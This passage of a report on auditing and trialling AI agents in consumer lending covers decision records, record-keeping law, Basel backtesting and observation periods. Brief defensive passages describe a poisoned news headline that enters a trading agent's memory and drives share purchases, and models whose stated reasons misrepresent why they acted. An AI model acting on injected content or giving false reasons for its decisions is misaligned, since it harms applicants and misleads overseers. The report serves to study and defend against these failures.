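| Both, compared | 1,000 complaints with no matching dispute | One complaint in ten went nowhere |

To make this comparison, the companies need to use the same reference number for each complaint, and someone has to be responsible for checking. The example lender could have the same problem with a vendor that verifies applicants' identities. If the vendor puts an application on hold and never tells the lender, the applicant has in effect been refused, but the lender has no record of it.

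An extra form, rather than a new model, caused the failure at Apple. The CFPB ordered Apple to test material changes to how it handles these disputes before making them. A lender should likewise recheck its records after changing a form or a screen, even if it hasn't changed the AI system.

### What a decision record contains

Suppose the example lender's system refuses an applicant because her debts are too high for her income, and she complains eight months later. A reviewer would need eight things to reconstruct the decision.

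| Part of the record | What the lender keeps | What a reviewer could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the system saw them | Income, debts and credit report, with the source and time of each | A wrong figure that somebody has since corrected |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, settings and instructions in use | An update that changed the answer |
| Tool calls | Each request to other software, and the reply | A failed lookup that the system read as "no income" |
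| Rules applied | The lending policy in force and the version the system used | A refusal under a policy the lender had withdrawn |
| Reasons | The factors behind the refusal and the wording sent to her | A letter that gives the wrong reason |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what they had in front of them | An approval by someone without the authority to give it |
| Effect | The letter or payment, with proof that it went out | A decision that nobody carried out, or that took effect twice |
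| Later correction | Any appeal or reversal, linked to the original decision | A mistake that the final figures hide |

The Apple Card case shows why corrections need to be linked to the original decision. Once the bank raised the two women's limits, an auditor who saw only the current figures would have found no gap between each woman's limit and her spouse's.

The record must contain the inputs that reached the model, which may differ from what the applicant supplied. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they deployed to check the identities of new customers for a consumer credit product. An earlier step extracted the necessary fields from customers' documents and passed only those to the model. If that step misread a date of birth, a reviewer with only the original document would see the correct date and be unable to explain the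 decision.

Timing can also mislead a reviewer. If the applicant repays a loan on the 1st of the month but the credit bureau doesn't add the repayment to her file until the 9th, a refusal on the 5th may have been correct on the data then available. The record should therefore include both the date she repaid the loan and the date the bureau added the repayment to her file.

The rules need particular care because a system can follow the wrong instruction exactly. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which a bank must resolve a doubt about a payment within eight units of time. A quick check takes two units of time and four of staff effort, while asking for clarification takes six units of time and one of effort. A bank that prioritizes speed for the customer would choose the quick check, while one that prioritizes saving staff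 effort would ask for clarification.

Now suppose the bank authorises the customer-first rule, but an error in passing it on reverses the priority. The system asks for clarification, gets a satisfactory answer and releases the payment. The amount, time and outcome are the same as they would have been if the bank had wanted to save effort. A reviewer can detect the error only by comparing the rule the bank authorised with the one the system applied. In the constructed tests, reversing the priority changed the system's choice in only 4 of 32 distinct situations, so a bank can't rely on unusual results to reveal such an error.

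### What American law requires a lender to keep

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state the specific principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2023 the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to choose reasons from a standard checklist unless those reasons reflect the real factors. It withdrew that warning in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues point out that the duty is in the regulation and that the 2026 amendments did not change that duty.

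The duty to keep records is less demanding. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, a lender must keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. It must also keep any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the decision notice and any written statement of reasons. The rule doesn't mention model versions, prompts or tool calls. A document that an agent retrieved and used would probably count as information used in the evaluation, but a record of the agent's version might not.

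The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, goes further in the lender's favour. It lets a lender keep only the items entered into a computer system if the decision was made mechanically from those items alone. This makes sense for a fixed scoring formula if the lender has also kept the formula, because anyone can enter the same items again and get the same score. It fits an agent badly, because an agent may look up further information during the case and may give a different answer to the same inputs. A lender could therefore meet its duty to keep records and still be unable to show that the reasons in its letter were the real ones.

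A lender could reduce this risk by limiting what the agent decides. The agent could collect the documents and extract the figures, and a conventional score or a fixed rule could then decide whether to refuse credit. The lender could work out the reason for a refusal from the score or rule, and would need the agent's records mainly to check the figures. It would lose any benefit it expected from the agent's judgement in difficult cases, but an accurate reason is also hardest to establish in those cases.

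### When the EU's logging rules will apply to credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Three of its articles deal with logs. In the original text they divide the work as follows:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that its operation is traceable.
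- **Article 19:** the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, keeps the logs that are under its control.
- **Article 26:** the deployer, which here is the lender using the system, keeps the logs that are under *its* control.

Articles 19 and 26 generally require logs to be kept for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the documents that EU financial services law already requires. Six months would be too short for the example lender, which counts defaults over 12 months and could lose the record of a loan before learning that it had defaulted. Earnest's settlement requires four years.

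The words "under its control" could also leave a gap like the one between Apple and Goldman Sachs. If a vendor runs the agent and stores its tool calls while the lender stores the final decisions, both may comply even though neither has a record that explains a refusal. The lender needs a contract that gives it the vendor's logs in a form it can match to its own cases.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027.

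The duties will apply to a system in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without the logs that the Act would require for a system introduced a month later.

Removing the human reviewers might end this exemption. The lender could argue that the software's design has not changed. A supervisor could answer that the Act treats human oversight as part of a system's design, since Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor's argument seems stronger where the lender must alter the workflow to send refusals without approval. In any case, an agent that relies on a vendor's language model may not keep the exemption for long, because a change of model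 could itself be significant.

### Decisions spread over several agents

A conventional credit model makes a decision in one calculation, so the lender can save the inputs and the result together. In a system of agents, one agent may retrieve the applicant's documents, another interpret them, and a third combine the findings into a decision. To explain a refusal, the lender then has to know which documents led to each finding and how each finding affected the decision.

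Reconstructing a decision is difficult even for a firm that logs a lot. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed, the agents logged their tool calls, but nobody could trace the logs to the customers' cases. The policy store also still contained a policy that the firm had replaced, so the agents kept asking some customers for checks they no longer needed. Internal audit, not security testing, found these problems. Guda and colleagues concluded that the firm should record the messages between agents and attach the same case number to every step. They are consultants describing one deployment of their own, but the logging fault is easy to imagine elsewhere, because logs that engineers use to fix software don't have to be organised by customer.

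Agents can also carry information from one case to another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, gives a fictional example. Someone alters a news headline to report that analysts have upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agent reads it on day 1 and stores in memory that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The record of the day 5 order might not include the headline, because the agent acted on its memory. A reviewer would need to know what was in the memory when the agent placed the order, when each item was added, and which other orders relied on it.

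A lending agent with a memory could make a similar mistake. If it noted after one suspicious application that payslips from a certain employer were often forged, it might refuse honest applicants from that employer for months, and each refusal would look like a separate judgement. The lender could prevent this by clearing the agent's memory after every application, but the agent could then not learn from real fraud.

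A reviewer with good records may still miss the mistake. In a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, cited by Ren and colleagues, the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of the runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A lender that uses a single agent when one is enough gives reviewers less to trace.

### Why a rerun is weak evidence

A lender can check a fixed formula's past decision by running it again on the same inputs, but research that Ren and colleagues cite found that language-model agents do not reliably repeat their decisions on identical inputs. If an agent would refuse a particular applicant on seven runs out of ten, a rerun after a refusal has a 30% chance of approving her, even if the lender's records are perfect. A matching answer doesn't prove that the rerun reproduced the original decision process, since the agent may have reached the same answer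 in a different way.

A provider's update may also have replaced the original system. Han points out that keeping the model at one version is not enough, because other things around the model that affect its answers can still change. Han uses the term *Verifiability Gap* for the shortfall between the verification a decision requires and what the surviving evidence allows. The gap depends partly on how long after the decision somebody asks. A lender that could easily verify a refusal after a week might be unable to do so when an examiner asks about it six months later.

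Repeatability can even be a bad sign. In Han's study of real credit applications, a system could reproduce its decisions perfectly yet have lost the ability to tell cases apart. A system that refuses every applicant, for example, will repeat every decision exactly. A lender should therefore save the original output and the steps that led to it, and use reruns as an extra check.

### Stated reasons and real reasons

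An agent can write a fluent explanation of any refusal, but it may not describe what produced the decision. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which models' stated reasons misrepresented why they had acted or which inputs had mattered. This is also a legal problem for lenders, because Regulation B requires the reasons they give for a refusal to be the factors they actually considered.

The lender can test a stated reason by changing the factor and running the case again, as long as it does so many times. Suppose the agent claims to have refused an applicant because her debts were 45% of her income. The lender runs her application 20 times as it stands and 20 times with the debts reduced to 30%:

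| Result of the test | Refusals at 45% | Refusals at 30% | What the lender can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Debt probably was a main reason |
| B | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Debt probably was not the reason, and the letter is likely to be wrong |

The test only shows how the system behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved when it refused her. It can also give result B when she had two problems that were each enough for a refusal, since removing one would leave the other. The lender would then have to change both together. Even so, result B is a good reason to hold back the letter until somebody has looked at the case.

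### Evidence that the agent does not control

Ren and colleagues turn these concerns into a rule: a firm should not sign off any stage of an agent's work on the agent's own account alone. Every stage that the agent touches should have at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control. They rank evidence in five levels, as an auditor might. For the example lender, the levels would be:

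| Level, from weakest to strongest | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent's explanation of why it refused |
| Internal records | Logs of tool calls, messages and memory |
| Repeating and stressing the decision | Reruns with one factor changed |
| Inspection of the model | Study of the data inside the model as it decides |
| Outside confirmation | A bank statement, or the credit bureau's own copy of a report |

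In the fictional NVIDIA example, the agent's account shows 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. That statement is more convincing than any answers the agent could give if questioned.

The survey also lists ten signals that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a trade, and ranks them by how often researchers record them. The most common is the agent's own reasoning and confidence, which is the weakest evidence. The least common are records from outside the firm and reruns on identical inputs. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The systems studied are mostly research systems, and a trading firm has to keep order records that a researcher doesn't, so the finding may make practice look worse than it is. Still, a firm can't copy a complete method from this literature.

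The rule is harder to apply to lending than to trading because outside records can confirm what happened but rarely why. A bank statement proves that a loan was paid out, and a credit bureau can confirm the report it supplied, but nobody outside the lender knows why the system refused an applicant. The best available evidence of the reasons is usually a test that changes the inputs to see whether the decision changes.

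### A completeness test for the example lender

The lender can measure audit completeness by trying to rebuild a random sample of past decisions. The method has four steps:

1. Draw decisions at random from a source that the AI system cannot write to.
2. Give each one to a reviewer who did not help to build the system. The reviewer may use the stored records but may not ask the agent or its developers.
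3. Ask the reviewer to rebuild all eight parts of the decision record, and to check the effect against the outside source.
4. Count a failure if any part that should exist is missing, contradicts another part, or cannot be tied to the case.

The source of the sample matters most. A sample drawn from the system's own log is easier to take, but it can't include decisions the system never logged. Suppose the lender pays out 2,000 loans in a month and 100 of them have no log entry. If the reviewer draws 300 cases from the log's 1,900 entries, all 300 might be perfect, and the lender would conclude that its records were almost complete. If the reviewer draws 300 payments from the ledger instead, about 15 will have no log entry, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a million.

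The payment ledger covers only approvals, because a refusal involves no payment. For refusals, the lender could use the credit bureau's invoices, which show whose reports it bought, or the email provider's record of letters sent. Neither would include an applicant whose case stopped before the lender ordered a report or wrote a letter. The lender could check for such gaps by submitting test applications and confirming that each one reaches the log. If the system loses 5% of applications at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 test applications will be missing from the log.

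Approving and refusing are separate powers, so each needs its own sample. For refusals, the threshold might be:

| Part | The lender's threshold for audit completeness |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lender can show how the system reached almost any refusal |
| Measure | Share of sampled refusals that a reviewer cannot fully rebuild |
| Required value | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 300 refusals from outside sources, spread over the whole period, with no failures |
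| On failure | Reviewers stay, the lender repairs the records, and testing starts again on new decisions |

The sample size comes from the rule of three. One failure in 300 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and six would raise it to about 3.9%. If a reviewer needs 45 minutes for each case, 300 cases take 225 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. Testing approvals as well would double the work.

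A system that passes could still produce a fair number of bad records. It would refuse about 2,000 applicants a month, so a 1% failure rate would mean 20 people a month whose refusals the lender could not properly explain. The lender can reduce that number cheaply by using ordinary software to match every payment and letter to a log entry each day. This would catch decisions with no record, and reviewers could then focus on the harder question of whether the records explain the decisions. An unexplained payment should stop the system immediately, since it could mean that the agent is moving money outside the lender's controls.

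Ren and colleagues propose automating some of the reviewers' work as well, with an audit agent that reads only records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement it makes. This could allow much larger samples. The lender would still need people to check some of the audit agent's work, particularly if the agent uses the same model as the system it audits, because both might miss the same problems.

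The sample also has to include old decisions. Records tend to get worse with age as vendors retire models, links stop working and the staff who understood the logs leave. A lender that reconstructs 300 refusals from last week has shown little about whether it could answer a complaint a year from now. The lender could require at least half the sample to be more than six months old, but a system that has been running for three months has no such decisions, so the lender would have to wait.

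## How long to watch a system: the Basel tests of banks' own risk models

Banks have to fund themselves partly with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let some banks calculate part of this requirement with their own models, provided the models have a track record of a set length. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets these conditions in standards that national regulators write into their own rules. It asks for a year of daily forecasts for trading models, and at least five years of data and three years of use for lending models. The difference is mostly due to *outcome delay*, the time between a decision and the event that shows whether it was right. A trading loss appears the next day, while a bad loan may take a year or more to default.

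These permissions affect how much capital a bank holds, not what a system may decide. They are still a useful precedent because the Committee published its thresholds for trading models along with the probability that applying them leads to a wrong conclusion about a model.

### A year of daily forecasts

Each day, the bank's trading model produces a figure called *value-at-risk*, which the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an *exception*. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

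The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, has the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. To get its capital requirement, the bank multiplies the model's measure of risk by a number that rises with the exceptions:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
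|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

If the model's risk estimate is $100 million, the bank now needs roughly $150 million of capital in the green zone and $200 million in the red zone, where the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model. The two columns of multipliers aren't directly comparable, because banks now apply the multiplier to *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days. But the penalties have hardly changed as a percentage. Five exceptions raise the requirement by 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

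Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, twice the expected 1%. If daily results are normally distributed, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, so a 13% increase restores the intended margin. The Committee noted that extreme losses are often more common than a normal distribution implies, in which case the bank would need a larger increase.

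Two counting rules make the test harder to game. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the higher count applies. The bank therefore can't use fee income or lucky trades made that day to hide a bad forecast. A day with a missing forecast or result also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The example lender could likewise count any refusal it can't reconstruct as wrongful.

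### How often the test gives the wrong answer

If the model fails on any one day with probability *p*, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the results for *k* = 0 to 4 gives the chance of staying in the green zone. An accurate model, with *p* at 1%, stays green 89.2% of the time and leaves the zone the other 10.8%. A model that fails twice as often as it claims stays green 43.9% of the time. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

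| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

Moving the boundary would reduce one error but increase the other. If a single exception were enough to reject a model, 92% of accurate models would fail. The Committee therefore decided against a single pass mark. The 1996 framework expected a bank in the yellow zone to prove that its model was sound, and required it to document an explanation for every exception. Incorrect position reports from an overseas office are a more serious explanation than a day of unusual market movements.

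More data would have made the test much better at telling good models from bad ones. With 1,000 days, the Committee's method for setting the zones would put the top of the green zone at 14 exceptions. An accurate model would exceed that limit about 8% of the time, and a model that produced exceptions at twice the intended rate would stay within it only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and few banks would keep the same model and the same kinds of position for that long. The Committee chose the most recent 12 months as a compromise between having many observations and testing regularly.

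The calculation depends on the days being independent, but exceptions tend to cluster when markets are turbulent. In 1996 the Committee accepted that a single major market shift could cause several exceptions, but it wanted supervisors to excuse a red result for this reason only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

The zones would be too lenient as a test for removing human reviewers. For the example lender's 300 refusals and its limit of 1%, the same method would put up to five wrongful refusals in the green zone. If 2% of a system's refusals were wrongful, it would pass 44% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the lender's own rule of no failures. A bank supervisor can tolerate such a weak test because the bank holds capital of one and a half times the measured risk even in the green zone, but applicants have no similar protection against a bad model.

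The lender could still use zones to monitor the system after granting it authority. If it checked 300 randomly chosen refusals a quarter, the yellow zone would start at six wrongful refusals and the red zone at eleven. The lender might bring reviewers back for part of the caseload after a yellow result and suspend the system's power to refuse after a red one.

### Testing each trading desk

A bank's overall result can hide a bad model on one trading desk, so the current standard also tests each desk separately. A desk loses permission to use its own model if, in 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The bank must then calculate that desk's capital requirement with the *standardised approach*, a formula set by regulators.

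These limits are generous. An accurate model would have only two or three exceptions at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level. According to the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose model has exceptions five times as often as it should has a 52% chance of staying within the 99% limit.

A second test, called *profit and loss attribution*, partly makes up for this weakness. Every day, the bank compares its risk model's figure for the desk's profit or loss with the figure from the systems that value the desk's positions for the accounts. After 250 days, it calculates two statistics. One is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both sets of figures rank the days in the same order from worst to best. The other is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets.

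| Result | Correlation | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 |

A desk is green only if both values are green, and it is red if either value is red. A red desk moves to the standardised approach. To return, it must be back in the green zone and have met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. The Basel Committee requires banks to repeat both desk-level tests every quarter.

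Exceptions are rare, so 250 days of testing provide only a few informative events, while the attribution test gets useful information from every day. The example lender could similarly compare the income its system extracts from each application with the income an underwriter extracts. If the system often got incomes slightly wrong, the lender would notice within days, long before it had found enough wrongful refusals to be sure of a problem.

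The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until a national regulator adopts them. A later version of the Committee's *Internal models approach* gives 1 January 2023 as the target date for the current market-risk tests, a year later than first planned. Adoption varies by country. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority planned to grant permission for the new approach one trading desk at a time. In Canada, the *Credit Risk* chapter of the 2026 capital guideline from OSFI, the national supervisor, takes its text from the Basel rules and lets only approved institutions use their own estimates.

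### Why credit models need years of evidence

For loans, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (short for internal ratings-based) lets banks calculate capital from their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose. It sets minimum periods for the evidence:

| Evidence | Consumer loans | Loans to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Data on how often borrowers default | 5 years | 5 years |
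| Data on losses after a default, and on the amount owed at the time | 5 years | 7 years |
| Use of the rating system before approval | 3 years | 3 years |

If the bank has relevant data for a longer period, it has to use them. One year would be too short. The bank measures defaults over 12 months, so a year after it starts lending, it has complete results only for its first loans. The estimate must also reflect the long-run average of yearly default rates, and one year provides only one such rate, however many loans the bank makes. The data should therefore include a representative mix of good and bad years.

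Some outcomes also take much longer than a year to appear. The Committee notes that in some countries default rates peak several years after banks make the loans, and that recoveries can be lowest several years after a default. A bank whose lending has grown quickly will have mostly young loans, so its recent default rate may be lower than its eventual rate. The Committee tells banks to add a margin to their estimates in such cases.

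The five years of data may come from other banks or outside sources if the borrowers are comparable, but the bank must show that it has itself used a similar rating system for three years. The ratings must play an essential part in approving loans and managing risk, so a system that the bank runs only to qualify for the IRB approach doesn't count. Three years of real use show how staff respond to the ratings, including when they overrule them. Banks must identify these overrides and track their performance.

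But three years of use are evidence of how a model and its users perform together. The Committee still requires enough human judgement and oversight to consider relevant information the model leaves out. A bank couldn't argue from this record alone that the model would do as well without people.

### The example lender's observation period

For any kind of decision, the wait for evidence has two parts:

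time to an answer = (cases needed ÷ cases per month) + outcome delay

In the trading test, nearly all of the wait goes on collecting cases. In lending, most of it is outcome delay.

The example lender wants to know whether defaults within 12 months have risen from 5% to 6%. As in its fairness test, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. It needs

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94))² / 0.01² ≈ 3,100 loans

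The lender would conclude that the rate had risen if about 175 or more of these borrowers defaulted. At 2,000 loans a month, it makes the 3,100 loans in under two months, and the last of them reach their first anniversary nearly 14 months after the start. The table shows that the wait depends little on the size of the rise.

| Rise in the default rate | Loans needed | Time to make them | Time to an answer |
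|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.5% | 12,100 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 | 1.6 months | 13.6 months |
| 5% to 7% | 820 | 12 days | 12.4 months |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 2 days | Just over 12 months |

A lender ten times as large would save only about six weeks on the test for a rise to 6%.

A system with a 6% default rate still has a 20% chance of passing this test. If the lender puts the burden of proof on the system, as it did for fairness, it should allow a system with a 6% rate only a 5% chance of passing. A test that meets this limit and still passes a system with a 5% rate 80% of the time needs about 3,300 loans. The extra 200 loans add about three days, so the lender has little reason to use the weaker test.

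The lender could shorten the wait by counting defaults sooner. Under the Basel definition, a borrower is in default after 90 days of arrears, although supervisors may allow up to 180 days for consumer loans. If the first payment is due a month after the loan, a borrower who never pays won't be in default under the 90-day rule until the fourth month. If half of all 12-month defaults happen within eight months, the lender would be comparing rates of 2.5% and 3%, which takes about 6,400 loans. It would have its answer after a little over 11 months, saving less than two and a half months. That answer would be wrong if the new system's bad loans tended to default earlier or later than the old system's.

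### Early signs of default

Missed first payments appear much sooner. In a made-up example, 2% of the lender's borrowers miss their first payment. Of those, 40% default within 12 months, compared with about 4.3% of the others, so the overall default rate is 5%. The lender could detect a rise in missed first payments from 2% to 3% with about 1,400 loans, within two months of starting.

Tracking missed first payments is a good way to catch fraud and gross errors, since someone who borrows under a false name may never pay at all. It works poorly for a system that slightly overestimates what people can afford, because those borrowers may pay for six months and then run out of money. In the example, only 16% of defaults come from people who missed the first payment. If defaults among everyone else rose from 4.3% to 5.3%, the overall default rate would reach 6% without any change in missed first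 payments.

A lender can therefore stop a trial because of a bad early sign, but it needs more than good early signs to finish one. It can use its old loans to check how reliable a particular sign is. If borrowers who were 30 days late at month four accounted for most later defaults in several past years, a low number of such borrowers in the trial would be fairly reassuring. But that relationship may not hold for a new system, which may approve different kinds of borrowers.

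### Running the system alongside underwriters

In *parallel running*, underwriters still decide every application while the system records what it would have decided. The underwriters shouldn't see its answers, because they might start to follow them. Applicants face no new risk, and the lender immediately gets evidence about approval rates, audit records and whether the system can handle the workload.

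Parallel running provides only part of the evidence about defaults. If the system and the underwriters disagree on 5% of the month's 4,000 applications, half in each direction, the results look like this:

| | Underwriter approves | Underwriter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **System would approve** | 1,900 loans, with outcomes after 12 months | 100 applicants, with no outcome |
| **System would refuse** | 100 loans, with outcomes after 12 months | 1,900 applicants, with no outcome |

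The 100 loans a month that the system would have refused give direct evidence about wrongful refusals. After three months the lender has made 300 of them, and if about 8% default, it can estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. It could then decide whether avoiding those defaults was worth losing the roughly 92% of applicants who repaid. It can't assume the same default rate for the 1,900 applicants whom both the system and the underwriters would refuse, since the underwriters presumably had reasons for treating the two groups differently. To learn about those applicants, the lender would need to approve a few of them at random.

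The main gap is the 100 applicants whom only the system would approve. They would start getting loans once the underwriters left. Of the 100 defaults a month on the underwriters' loans, eight are on loans the system would have refused, which leaves 92. If 10% of the newly approved applicants defaulted, the system's total would be 102 defaults on 2,000 loans, or 5.1%. If half defaulted, it would be 142, or 7.1%. A parallel run can't distinguish between these cases, however long it lasts, because these applicants don't get loans while it runs.

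It also can't show how fraudsters would behave once nobody was reviewing the files. After the parallel run, the lender therefore needs a period in which the system makes real decisions, and it can limit the damage by starting small. If the system decided a quarter of the small loans without review, it would approve 500 a month. Collecting 3,100 loans would take just over six months, and the lender would have its answer after about 18 months instead of 14. If the true default rate turned out to be 6%, the lender would have had about 90 extra defaults by then, compared with about 270 at full volume.

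### Supervised trials in Britain

Supervisors have begun running live trials with fixed periods. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, firms that are ready to use AI get help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai, to test and monitor their systems. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms and a process of about 12 months.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
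| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms include | Gain Credit, Monzo, NatWest, Santander | Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS |
| Uses | Many in retail financial services | Include payments made by agents, credit score insights for consumers, and detection of money laundering |

The FCA (2026) expected the second group to finish by the end of the year. The programme's evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025), so there is no evaluation yet of how the systems performed.

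On 19 October 2026 the FCA published guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), with examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the trials. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny of how firms use AI and advises them to have evidence ready. The guidance explains how existing rules apply, in line with the FCA's long-standing position that it won't write AI-specific rules.

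The second group's trials last about nine months, which is long enough for some uses and too short for others. When an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, someone usually notices within days or weeks. If an agent made 3,000 payments and nobody had reported a mistake a month later, the firm could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%. A loan made on the first day of the trials would not be a year old until April 2027, after the evaluation report is due. The uses the FCA lists for this group don't include approving loans, but a lender shouldn't treat nine months as a standard period for its own trial.

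The participants also applied to take part and knew the regulator was watching, so they may have been more careful than firms usually are. The evaluation will be most useful to other firms if it reports how many cases are behind each result and whether a person approved each action.

### When the model changes before the loans mature

Vendors often replace language models within months. If the example lender starts its trial in January and the vendor replaces the model every July and January, the lender will get its answer about defaults in mid-February of the next year. By then the vendor will have replaced the model twice, so the lender will have good evidence about a system it no longer uses.

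The Basel credit rules are lenient about a similar problem, in that a bank can improve its rating system without restarting the three years of prior use. For loans to companies, though, the bank must then add a greater margin of caution to its default estimates. This compromise works better for a conventional credit model than for a language model, because the bank knows what it changed in its own model and can document it, whereas a vendor may replace a language model without explaining how the new model's judgements will differ.

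The lender doesn't have to start again completely, because some of its evidence concerns the applicants or the surrounding software rather than the model.

| Evidence | After a new model version | Time to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Past applications and whether borrowers repaid | Carries over | None |
| Completeness of the audit records | Carries over in part, if the surrounding software is the same | Days for new test cases; the check on old records has to wait |
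| Matched pairs of applications | Gather again | Hours or days |
| Approval-rate ratio | Gather again, using stored applications | Days |
| Test of 300 refusals | Gather again | Days or weeks |
| Defaults on loans that the system approved | Carries over only as far as the two versions agree | Up to 14 months |
| Reactions of fraudsters and staff | Gather again in live use | Months |

Most of the quick methods depend on *replay*, in which the lender runs the new version on old applications. The approval-rate test, which took four months with new applicants, might take a few days with 17,000 stored applications if current applicants are similar to past ones. The Basel rules similarly require banks to keep borrower data in enough detail to assign past borrowers to new risk grades if they later refine the system. A lender that kept only its final decisions could not replay old applications, so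 good audit records also shorten later observation periods.

Replay can make a language model look better than it is. If a model's training text includes news that an employer collapsed in 2026, the model may refuse 2025 applications from that employer's workers and appear to have predicted their defaults. The lender could remove employers' names and other identifying details, or use only loans made after the model's training data end, though many of those loans would be less than a year old.

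The lender can also use replay to calculate how much of the old evidence about defaults still applies. Suppose the old version approved 2,000 applicants, of whom 100 defaulted, and the new version replaces 40 of the 2,000 with other applicants. In the worst case, the 40 it dropped would all have repaid and the 40 it added would all default, which makes 140 defaults, or 7%. If it replaced only ten, the worst case would be 110 defaults, or 5.5%. A lender with a 6% limit on defaults could then accept the new version immediately, as long as its sample was large enough and its applicants hadn't changed. With 40 replacements, it would need more evidence about the applicants whom only the new version approves. Collecting that evidence is a far smaller task than a new trial, though the loans would still take a year to mature.

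The worst-case calculation works only for a version that makes nearly the same decisions as the last one, so it is least useful for a model meant to be much better. Under the Agent Reliability Profiles proposal, specified changes would invalidate earlier evidence, whereas the example lender would have to decide for itself whether each change does so.

The lender could avoid much of this problem by leaving the decision to a conventional score, which also makes refusals easier to explain. The 14 months of evidence would then be mostly about the score, which the lender controls. After each vendor update, the lender would need to recheck the figures the language model extracts, but a few hundred documents with known answers would be enough to detect most serious faults. Alternatively, the lender could pay the vendor to keep one version running for at least 18 months. The lender would have to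 forgo better models during that time, and might have to replace the version four months after it finished testing it.

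## Authority extended before the market turned: Zillow Offers

In 2021 the American property website Zillow gave more authority to the pricing system in its home-buying business, Zillow Offers. The business bought houses for cash at prices based largely on its own forecasts, then resold them. Like a lender, it found out whether a decision was sound only after committing the money, in this case months later. Purchases rose fivefold between the first and third quarters. On 2 November Zillow announced that it was closing the business, with expected write-downs of more than half a billion dollars.

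### How Zillow priced a house

Each offer began with the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic estimate of a home's current value. Investors who later sued the company describe the original process in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022):

1. Pricing analysts adjusted the estimate, and models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change by then.
2. Zillow offered the owner roughly the price it expected to get.
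3. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer.
4. Zillow bought the home, repaired it and put it back on the market.

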